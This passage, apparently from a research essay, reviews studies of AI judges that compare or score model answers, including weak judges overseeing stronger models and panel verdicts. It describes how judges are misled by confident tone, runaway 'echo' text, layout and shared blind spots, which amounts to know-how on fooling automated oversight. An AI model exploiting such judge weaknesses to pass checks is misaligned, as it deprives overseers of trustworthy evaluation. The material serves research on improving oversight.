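Using several judges doesn't remove this ceiling. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a typical panel as a group of models that each choose A or B, with the majority deciding. On five benchmarks, the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, with the highest rate on LLMBar. The paper proposes a risk score for sending doubtful verdicts to a human. The score rises when the panel has no clear favourite, when a judge departs from what the others' verdicts would predict, and when changing the order of the answers or the wording of the criteria changes the verdicts. It needs no answer key and ranked the panels' errors better than the simpler measures it was compared with. But it only estimates whether the panel picked the right winner. Given the two drug-dose drafts, every judge would probably favour A in either order, so the score would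 be low and no human would look at them.

Recent tests by Yagubyan and by Feng and colleagues let judges declare a tie but not reject both answers. The forms at Arena, Scale AI and NVIDIA do allow people to reject both, but they collect opinions and have no answer key to check them against. To test how judges handle pairs in which both answers are wrong, a benchmark would have to include pairs known to be of this kind and count "neither" as the correct verdict. It would also have to report accuracy on the other pairs separately, because a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the pairs with two wrong answers.

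### The less harmful of two harmful answers

Some judges compare responses directly on harm. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two responses and chooses between them according to a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful one. These choices replace human judgments about harm in the preference data.

A judge asked which of two responses is less harmful can choose one even when both are dangerous. The *Llama 2* paper cites detailed instructions for making a bomb as an example of a response that is helpful but unsafe. If two responses both contain such instructions and one leaves out a step, that one is less harmful. The judge is correct to choose it, but nobody should send it.

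When every response is unsafe, it can be unclear which is worse. Suppose one response explains how to build a working bomb and handle the parts safely, while the other contains a mistake that would probably injure the user. The first is more dangerous to other people and the second to the user. A judge told only to pick the less harmful response has to decide whose injuries matter more, and two judges who decide differently will give opposite labels for the same pair.

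Sometimes the candidates are equally harmful. For example, one answer might recommend giving a child 3,000 milligrams of a drug and another 4,000, when either dose would be fatal. A judge who has to choose between them will fall back on something else, such as the clearer layout or the more caring tone, and the developer will record the choice as a judgment about harm.

Choosing the lesser harm makes sense when doing nothing isn't possible, as when a doctor has only two risky treatments for a dying patient. A chatbot can usually refuse or refer the user to someone else, so the less harmful of two harmful drafts is rarely its least harmful option. But as Christiano argued, the comparison can still guide training when every output is bad.

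Meta trained its safety reward model on safety comparisons, 35% of which had two unsafe responses. It left out pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, which gave it some protection against annotators who rewarded helpful but dangerous answers. It had no such protection when both responses were unsafe, because the safety label was the same whichever one the annotator chose. For example, the label would not show whether an annotator had preferred the more complete or the less complete of two bomb recipes.

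## Whether comparing is easier for a weaker judge

Christiano and colleagues found that comparing is easier for people than scoring, but an overseer's judge is often weaker than the model it checks. A weaker judge can still be better at ordering answers than at grading them, because comparing removes any error it makes equally on every answer to a prompt. Comparing doesn't remove its mistakes about particular answers. Few studies have had a weaker judge both compare and grade.

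### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

We can model a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus two errors. One applies equally to every answer to the prompt, perhaps because the judge is lenient about medical questions. The other applies to a single answer, perhaps because the judge misread a line of it.

score A = quality of A + shared error + error on A

score B = quality of B + shared error + error on B

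Subtracting one from the other gives

score A − score B = quality of A − quality of B + error on A − error on B

and the shared error has gone. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 4, the error on each answer has a variance of 1, and all the errors are independent. A single score then has a standard error of √(4 + 1), or about 2.24 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41.

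If the answers have true qualities of 6 and 4, the pass mark is 5 and the errors follow a bell curve, the judge orders the answers correctly 92% of the time but puts each one on the correct side of the pass mark only 67% of the time. But grading can be easier than comparing when both answers are far below the pass mark. If their qualities are 1.5 and 1, the same judge orders them correctly only 64% of the time, and correctly fails the better one 94% of the time.

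Whether comparing helps also depends on how much of the error is shared between the two answers. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the separate error on each answer has a variance of 4, the standard error of a single score is still 2.24, but that of the difference is now 2.83.

In the drug-dose case, a judge who wrongly believes that 3,000 milligrams is a normal dose for a child will overrate both drafts by the same amount. The error cancels when the judge compares them, so the judge still correctly prefers draft A. If one draft said 300 milligrams and the other 3,000, the same false belief would lower the first score and raise the second, and the difference between the scores would be wrong by the sum of the two errors.

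This model explains why a judge may order answers better than it grades them, but it doesn't explain why an overseer should ask for comparisons instead of collecting scores and ranking the answers by them. Subtracting two separate scores also cancels the shared error, as long as the error was the same both times. Asking for comparisons would help if the judge's leniency drifted between scores. If the shared error were instead drawn independently for each score, with the original variances, the difference between two separate scores would have a standard error of √10, or 3.16, against 1.41 for answers judged together. Comparisons would also help if the judge's scores were too coarse to separate two answers, or if one answer drew attention to a mistake in the other.

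### Less noise, but less information

Comparing also discards information. If a judge scores two answers 7.2 and 4.1, reporting only which one won loses the 3.1-point gap. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) makes this point with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that no estimate from processed data can beat the best estimate from the original data. If judges compared two items by privately scoring each and reporting which scored higher, the comparisons could never be better data than the scores. Comparisons can be better only if judges are less noisy when they compare, and the reduction in noise outweighs the lost information.

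The paper's experiments support the first half of that condition. On a variety of tasks, a single score was often significantly noisier, on average, than a single comparison. Its estimates from comparisons were more accurate than those from scores when the comparisons were not too noisy.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) works out how low that is. It assumes bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ for comparisons and σ_c for scores, and an equal number of comparisons for each pair. It then compares the lowest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve with each kind of data. Comparisons give the lower error if σ_c² is above a certain multiple of σ², and scores do if it is below another, smaller multiple. Between the two thresholds, the theory doesn't settle which is better. Both multipliers depend only on σ and on a bound B on the items' qualities. Once there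 are enough measurements, the number of items and the size of the budget don't affect which kind of data is better.

Whether comparing is better therefore depends, even in theory, on how noisy a particular judge is at each task, which the overseer can measure. But the calculation treats errors as noise that averages out over many judgments, and a weaker judge's false beliefs don't average out. A judge who thinks 3,000 milligrams is the right dose will think so on every trial.

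### Ranking models with a judge that can't answer the questions

The best evidence for comparisons comes from a judge that could answer hardly any of the questions itself. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so models had to write out their answers. For each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy, then tried to reproduce that ranking with judges that couldn't see the answer key.

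In one method, the judge read two models' answers to the same question and had to choose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices. In the baseline method, which they call the direct judge, the same judge read each answer alone and labelled it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the model had attempted an answer and the judge didn't know whether it was correct, the judge had to guess.

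Comparing had no general advantage for competent judges. On four of the five benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, but it did slightly better on all four when it graded them directly. It ranked in the top half of the models itself on these benchmarks, so it could often tell whether an answer was right. OpenAI's stronger o3 also did slightly better on average by grading.

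On SimpleQA, by contrast, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of questions correctly, while the best of the eleven models it judged was right on 54% of the questions it attempted. Comparisons misordered 11 of the 55 model pairs (20%), and direct grading misordered 21 (38.2%). Random ordering would misorder about half.

The next table gives SimpleQA results for four weak judges and o3. Except for the gpt-oss-20b figures, the percentages are converted from the rank correlations Remeli and Hardt report.

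| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Model pairs misordered by comparison | Model pairs misordered by direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Comparing was better for three of the four weak judges, although for gpt-oss-120b the difference was small. With phi-4, even the comparisons were not much better than a random ordering.

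The exception, Google's gemma-3-27b-it, marked 91.3% of attempted answers correct, which made it nearly useless as a grader. But its few "incorrect" labels fell mostly on the worst models, and this was enough to rank the models well. The three least accurate models, which were right on 4% to 11% of the questions they attempted, had between 7.6% and 21.6% of their answers marked incorrect, compared with 1.2% to 2.2% for the three most accurate. An overseer who used the same labels to decide which answers to release would have accepted most of the worst models' wrong answers. Grades can therefore also rank models well while setting a poor standard for accepting answers.

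Phi-4's grading failed because it labelled 76.7% of non-answers, such as "I don't know", as incorrect, which lowered the scores of models that admitted ignorance. The accuracy ranking didn't penalise these models, because it counted only attempted questions. For the comparison method, Remeli and Hardt left out every pair that contained a non-answer. Part of the advantage of comparing on SimpleQA may come from this difference in the tests. The difference is unlikely to explain all of it, since comparing also worked better on MMLU-Pro, where phi-4 misordered about 5% of model pairs by comparison and 55% by grading.

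### Signal in pairs that are both right or both wrong

About 58% of the comparisons in the study were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones. A ranking that gpt-oss-20b produced from these comparisons alone misordered only 16% of model pairs on average. The judge must have favored some feature other than correctness that the better models' answers more often had.

Part of it was what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model keeps writing after its final answer, repeating a phrase or inventing further questions and answers. Echo appeared in 65% of the answers to BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of those from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. It was more common in wrong answers, so a judge that penalised it would tend to favour the more accurate model even when both answers were right.

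To test whether echo caused the judge's choices, they took 500 pairs in which neither answer had any and added it by pasting the question and answer three more times at the end. The judge, o3, originally preferred answer A in 65% of pairs. This fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it. In the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the effect was much smaller and not distinguishable from zero. With so few pairs, however, the confidence interval includes a drop of up to 21 percentage points, so echo may still have affected o3's choices there.

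This helps explain how a judge can rank models without being able to answer the questions. It can use signs that correlate with accuracy across models, such as poor formatting or runaway text. The ranking is valid only while that correlation holds, and the study didn't test whether it holds for models trained to win comparisons. The signs are even weaker evidence about a single answer, because a model can stop neatly after its final answer and still be wrong.

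Remeli and Hardt also warn that the rankings don't detect "collective incompetence", where every model fails. Even if the judge had ranked the three worst models on SimpleQA perfectly, the ranking would not have shown that each was wrong on about nine in ten of the questions it attempted.

### Ordering two models and checking one answer

Ranking models is much easier than judging a single answer, because errors can average out over many questions. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 questions, and A's answer is always better. The judge picks the better answer only 55% of the time, independently on each question. A then wins 550 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the judge ranks A above B with a probability of about 99.9%, even though it errs on about 45% of the questions.

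The example is a favorable case because every comparison in it is informative about which model is better. If A gives the better answer to 60% of questions and B to the other 40%, the same judge will pick A in 51% of comparisons (55% of 60%, plus 45% of 40%). After 1,000 questions, the probability that A is ahead is only about 73%. It takes about 24,000 questions to reach 99.9%.

Independent verdicts matter just as much. If the 1,000 questions were 50 questions in 20 nearly identical versions each, and the judge gave the same verdict on every version of a question, there would be only 50 independent verdicts. The probability of ranking the models correctly would then be about 76%, even if A's answer were better every time. If a bias toward B's style led the judge to pick B in 51% of comparisons, adding questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

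The 55% judge is therefore useful to an overseer choosing which of two models to buy, but not to one deciding whether to show a nurse one particular dose. Asking the judge about that dose 1,000 times wouldn't help much, because it would have the same gaps in its knowledge each time.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-N sampling falls between these cases, with several answers but only one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied it using 5,000 Arena prompts, each with four answers from Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. Landesberg used reference scores for every answer to calculate recovery, the judge's gain over a random choice divided by the gain from always choosing the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was only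 21.0%.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different numbers, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got equal scores. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the two answers directly in 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (These pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the recovery figures.) GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show. Among the 3,662 pairs it had scored equally although the reference scores differed, it now named a winner in 97.9% and was right in 78.5%.

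This is good evidence that asking for a comparison can get better judgments from a judge. It is weaker evidence that comparing is the easier task, because the same study found that GPT-5 was worse at telling apart answers to the same prompt than at telling apart answers in general. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the two sets of prompt averages, so GPT-5 was better at recognising which prompts had received good answers than at recognising the best answer to a prompt.

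In the simple error model, a judge's scores for answers to the same prompt share an error and a level of quality that the judge assesses no better than anything else. For GPT-5, the shared part of the scores contained much of what it had judged correctly. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the shared part, including any accurate judgment in it.

This doesn't show that GPT-5 could have applied a pass mark. A correlation isn't affected by overall leniency, so a judge that gave every answer 30 points too many would have the same correlation. A lower correlation within prompts also doesn't prove that the errors there were larger, because the four answers came from similar models and differed little in quality, which lowers any correlation. A judge can look very good at comparing if one of the candidates is obviously bad. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answer to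 each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%.

The benefit of comparing also disappeared in a stricter test, in which a judge compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is too far from the 21.0% in the main test to be reliable. Comparisons did much better than scores (51.3% against 20.7%) on a larger set of 3,741 prompts, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons. It is still unclear whether comparing helps in best-of-four selection.

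### Models that judge their own answers

Several studies have models choose among their own answers, so the judge is exactly as capable as the model it judges. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write up to 16 solutions to programming and mathematics problems and then pick one. In the pointwise version, the model rated each solution alone from 1 to 10. In the pairwise version, it saw two solutions together and rated both on the same scale. A solution's final score was its share of wins, with more weight on wins by a large margin. Later rounds matched solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

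Pairwise judging picked correct solutions more often than pointwise judging. On the CodeContests programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's chosen solution was correct in 73.3% of cases with pairwise judging and 66.1% with pointwise. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 46.1% and 39.4%. Singh and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, with eight attempted fixes for each. Pairwise judging chose a working fix for 100 bugs, pointwise judging for 85, and taking the first attempt every time for 79.

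Pairwise judging again did better partly because the pointwise scores bunched at the top. On one programming problem, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the pointwise judge gave 12 of them the full 10 points and chose a program that was too slow. On another, it gave the only correct solution 8 points and a wrong one 10. Pairwise judging found a correct solution both times.

If coarse scores are the problem, averaging several scores for each answer should help. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark on which Singh and colleagues had also reported results, repeated pointwise scoring reached a similar peak accuracy to pairwise judging. On mathematics and puzzles, rating answers together in random groups of four was still 2 to 7 percentage points better than the stronger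 of repeated pointwise scoring and pairwise judging. So at least some of the benefit of judging answers together comes from something other than breaking ties.

One example shows where the benefit of comparing may come from. The problem gives three equations in positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. The right answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of 128 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, 45 were right and 67 gave 576. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model rate one of these wrong solutions on its own 20 times, and it gave the full 10 points 19 times. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of those trials, the judge compared 1/576 with 576, considered which was possible and found the false assumption.

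Here, seeing other answers improved the judge's absolute grade as well as the ranking, because they included an alternative the judge could check. In this case, three other answers chosen at random will include at least one right answer about 73% of the time. If all four solutions had said 576, the judge would have had no such prompt to look again. A judge comparing the two drug-dose drafts has the same problem, because both say 3,000.

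### What repetition leaves behind

Buvanesh and colleagues also measured how much of a judge's error extra computation can remove. For a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, let p be the probability that the judge ranks the incorrect one at least as high. They split this into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

They call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance, where p is the probability that the judge gets a given pair wrong. If the judge is wrong half the time, each is 0.25. If it is wrong 90% of the time, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, because the judge is consistently wrong.

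Averaging more ratings makes the ranking more consistent. If the correct answer's ratings are higher on average, p falls towards 0 and the error disappears, but if the incorrect answer's are higher, p rises towards 1 and the judge gets the ranking wrong more consistently. In the experiments, the variance kept falling as the judges gave more ratings, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would eventually make up 91% to 99%.

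Judging in groups reduced the bias compared with judging alone, but much of it remained. With 128 candidates, the chosen answer was correct less often than at least one candidate was, by an average of 14.3 percentage points. The gap was about 9 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight of its own attempts at computer tasks.

Unlike the errors that cancel, which affect both answers alike, these remaining mistakes are shared by the solver and the judge. A model that makes a false assumption when solving a problem may accept the same assumption when judging. The judge then favours answers that contain the assumption over those that don't, and neither subtracting scores nor repeating the judgment removes this error. Using a judge with different blind spots might remove it. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's programming answers, the share of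 correct choices rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. But GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, and an overseer of the strongest systems has no more capable judge to use.

### Judges that really were weaker

Most of this evidence doesn't involve a weaker judge. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers from weaker Llama models, and Singh and colleagues used the same model to answer and to judge. Buvanesh and colleagues tested one smaller judge, Qwen3.5-2B, on answers from Qwen3.5-4B, but it only rated answers in groups, so the test can't show whether grading each answer alone would have been harder for it. Remeli and Hardt had much weaker judges both compare and grade answers on SimpleQA, but they measured the ranking of models.

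The most direct test for choosing single answers is in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini to judge GPT-5.2's answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The first judge was modestly weaker than the model it judged, and the second was much weaker. On 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the most common of eight answers was correct 48% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

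The judges chose among eight answers to each question in one of three ways:

- **Separate approval:** the judge checked each answer alone on five aspects, such as its logic or its use of domain knowledge, and the answer with the most approvals won.
- **General comparison:** answers met in a knockout tournament, and the judge was asked five times which of the two was better.
- **Comparison by aspect:** the tournament was the same, but the judge compared the two answers once on each of the five aspects.

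In both tournaments, the judge saw each pair in both orders and had the option of expressing no preference. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and the chess task requires a legal move.

| Answers from | Judge | Task | Separate approval | General comparison | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
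| | | HMMT | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| | | Humanity's Last Exam | 46.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| | | Chess | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | AIME | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| | | HMMT | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| | | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| | | Chess | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

Comparison by aspect beat separate approval in all eight rows and on a task of choosing good chess moves, which Guan and Du scored differently from the others. For seven of the ten combinations of model and task, the confidence interval for the improvement excludes zero. This supports their view that a weaker judge can often tell which of two answers is better even when it would struggle to say whether either is correct.

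However, the gains were small where the judge was furthest behind. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a correct answer to 149 of the 300 questions by comparing and to 139 by separate approval. Taking Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common answer, without a judge, would have got 144 right. Separate approval was also at a disadvantage, because five yes-or-no verdicts give an answer only six possible totals, and ties were broken at random. Comparing also used more input tokens, up to about four times as many.

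The results for general comparisons are harder to reconcile with the idea that comparing is simply easier. These comparisons did worse than separate approval on every row of the table, although they used the same judge model and up to five votes per match. GPT-5-mini lost almost nine percentage points on AIME when it judged which of two answers was better overall instead of checking single answers on specific aspects. These weaker judges did better when they were asked something specific about one answer than when they had to compare two answers on a vague standard.

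## When comparing misleads the judge

Two answers to the same question usually differ in length, tone and layout as well as in quality. A judge who sees them side by side will notice these differences even when they are irrelevant to the standard. Suppose one draft hesitantly tells the nurse to give 300 milligrams, and another confidently tells her to give 3,000, which would be lethal. A judge who doesn't know the correct dose may find each draft plausible on its own and give both a 4 out of 5. If the same judge has to choose the better draft, they have little to go on except confidence, so they choose the one that recommends 3,000 milligrams.

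In the simple error model, a confident tone adds an error to only one answer's score, so subtracting the scores doesn't remove it. Suppose the tone adds 0.3 points. If the judge can see that the other answer is 2 points better, the tone doesn't change the verdict. If the judge sees the other answer as only 0.2 points better, or equally good, the confident answer wins. GPT-5's comparisons in Landesberg's study were also least reliable when the answers were close in quality. They were right 66.3% of the time when the gap was small and 94.1% when it was large.

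This error would affect separate scores too, although rounding might hide it. But comparing may make the error larger by drawing the judge's attention to the most visible difference between the answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by attending to only a few features, and suspect that language models do something similar.

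### Adding a confident tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers in more appealing styles (assertive, long-winded or flattering) and checked whether judges changed their verdicts. They told the rewriting model to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. For example, one original answer to a sum about bus passengers gives 15 instead of the correct 38, and the assertive version calls it "indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

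The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older models. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and also scored single answers from 1 to 7. The team then rewrote the judge's less preferred answer and asked the judge again. The result counted as a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

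Comparisons flipped about 35% of the time and scores about 9%. Across the twelve combinations of judge and style, the rate ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for scores. The large judges flipped about as often as the small ones.

These two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a coarse score can hide a change in the judge's opinion. Suppose a judge rates two answers 5.3 and 5.0 before rounding, and a confident tone raises the second to 5.4. The comparison flips, but both scores still round to 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that scores do hide preferences this way. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of RewardBench pairs. Averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

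Tripathi and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which should have made exact ties rare. Yet in a separate test with answers of equal quality, the judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of pairs, so either the team rounded the averages or the judges put nearly all the probability on one number. The paper doesn't give a tie rate for MT-Bench. If half the MT-Bench pairs had tied at the start and still counted in the total, 9% of all pairs would be 18% of the pairs that could have flipped, which is still well below 35% but much closer to it.

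A flip on MT-Bench isn't necessarily a mistake, either, because the questions are open-ended and a reader might reasonably prefer a more confident answer to some of them. Tripathi and colleagues say they measured changes of verdict there, not accuracy.

Their other tests had a clear standard. They wrote 400 requests that each combined a question with three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or including a certain word, and a program checked whether the answers complied. In the test with answers of equal quality, both answers followed all three instructions, and the judges were told to consider only that. The right verdict was a tie, but the judges declared one in only 2–7% of comparisons. Models also pick winners between good answers that they score almost equally, often inconsistently, but in this test the added style shifted the verdicts in a predictable direction.

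The strongest evidence against comparing comes from pairs in which one answer followed every instruction and the other broke at least one. Without added style, the two large judges usually preferred the compliant answer, whether they compared or scored. When the noncompliant answer was rewritten to sound assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while scoring stayed about as accurate. Coarse scores can't explain this result, because a judge was right only if it scored the compliant answer higher. The judges could evidently detect the broken instructions, but comparing led them to give those less weight than the tone.

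A judge can rank the same two answers differently depending on which other answers it compares them with. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them with a fourth. This reversed the order of the two remaining answers in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced answer stood.

### Judges that notice the flaw and choose the flawed answer

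Jeong and colleagues had found a similar problem a year earlier with 319 of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good only on the surface. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often four OpenAI models agreed with people about which answer was better. The "separate analysis" columns show the results with the team's proposed remedy.

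| Judge | Adversarial: scored separately | Adversarial: compared | Adversarial: compared after separate analysis | Ordinary: scored separately | Ordinary: compared | Ordinary: compared after separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
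| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges did better by scoring on the adversarial pairs and by comparing on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain part of the advantage of comparing on MT-Bench, since the separate scores there were whole numbers. But the judges also did 4 to 12 percentage points better by comparing on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where the team used finer scores.

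GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge, picked the right answer only 36.1% of the time when comparing answers. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so an overseer would have done better to reverse its verdicts. Scoring the answers separately raised its accuracy only to about 50%, so it no longer favored the wrong answer but still did no better than guessing.

To find out what was going wrong, the team had a judge write down the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and chosen it anyway. (Two of the paper's authors did the reading, and they concentrated on the weaknesses of the worse answer, so the figure is a rough one.)

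Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. The judge then reads both answers and both analyses, and picks a winner. In one case from the paper, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth when it wrote its reasoning with both answers in view. When it analysed the list alone, it noticed that the user had asked for only one example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

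The remedy seems to help because the analyses are written separately. When GPT-4o mini wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 68.7%, hardly better than without any analysis. The average improvement of 24.48% that the paper reports on these pairs is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain is about 11, or about 9 without Llama 3.1, whose accuracy before the remedy differs between two of the paper's tables. The gain for GPT-4o was only 0.3 points, and the remedy slightly reduced the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini on ordinary answers.

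PREPAIR requires an extra call for each answer, although the overseer can reuse the analysis in every comparison that includes that answer. It still picks a winner when both answers are bad.

The version that Jeong and colleagues published at a workshop in November 2025 makes the same claims in its abstract. Other work supports the finding that weaker judges are more sensitive to the method. *ReIFE* (2024), which tested 15 ways of judging on 25 models, found that less capable models gained more from better methods, and that the best method can depend on the model. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Wang, Zhang and Choi found almost no difference for GPT-4o, which was right 79.8% of the time by scoring and 79.4% by comparing. But Llama-3.1-8B fell from 58.8% to 44.1% when it compared, and Mistral-7B from 49.1% to 36.3%. (These figures are for judges that didn't write out their reasoning.)

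### When ratings and rankings disagree

If comparing changes what a judge attends to, ratings and rankings of the same answers should often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison for about 59% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

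Most of these disagreements were cases in which one method produced a tie and the other a winner.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The percentages in the "opposite winners" row are low only because ties were so common. Among pairs with a winner under both methods, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the ratings and rankings had been unrelated, with the same share of ties, they would still have given the same result for about 33% of the human pairs and 38% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. The actual agreement was only slightly higher.

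Human ratings and rankings disagree with each other about as much as people who rank disagree among themselves. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the two methods could therefore be ordinary noise on answers that are close in quality, rather than a sign that people want different things when they rate and when they rank. The team found that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer to each other than those in consistent pairs.

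The study also looked for a systematic difference between what annotators reward when rating and when comparing, but its evidence is mixed. According to the abstract, annotators give denser answers higher ratings but favour accuracy in comparisons. In a worked example, however, they preferred the denser answer in the comparison and gave it a low rating.

When the ratings of two responses contradict their ranking, at least one of the two signals is unreliable for that pair, but we can't tell which without an answer key.

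The choice of evaluation method can affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and measured how often each system beat a reference model. When people compared the answers, the system trained on rankings improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings system and 5.0 for the ratings system. Rankings may capture real differences in quality that ratings miss, or the rankings system may have learned to pick answers that look good next to another answer. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons couldn't tell which explanation is right.

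### When the advantage of comparing holds

There is good evidence for comparing when the answers are ordinary. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two model judges assess six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. For the attributes it mainly studied, the judges' assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared the pieces and 0.36 when they scored each one separately. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven separate scores per piece of advice, or 1.6 comparisons. The comparisons also matched human rankings somewhat better than separate scores did (73% against 63–69%), which matters because two judges can agree by sharing a bias. For general quality, though, separate scores were already more reliable.

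Some of the advantage of comparing may not come from ranking answers better. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), models that compared papers came closer to human scores than models that rated them, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each method's base rate. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well but were in the wrong place on the scale, which an overseer can correct with a sample of human scores.

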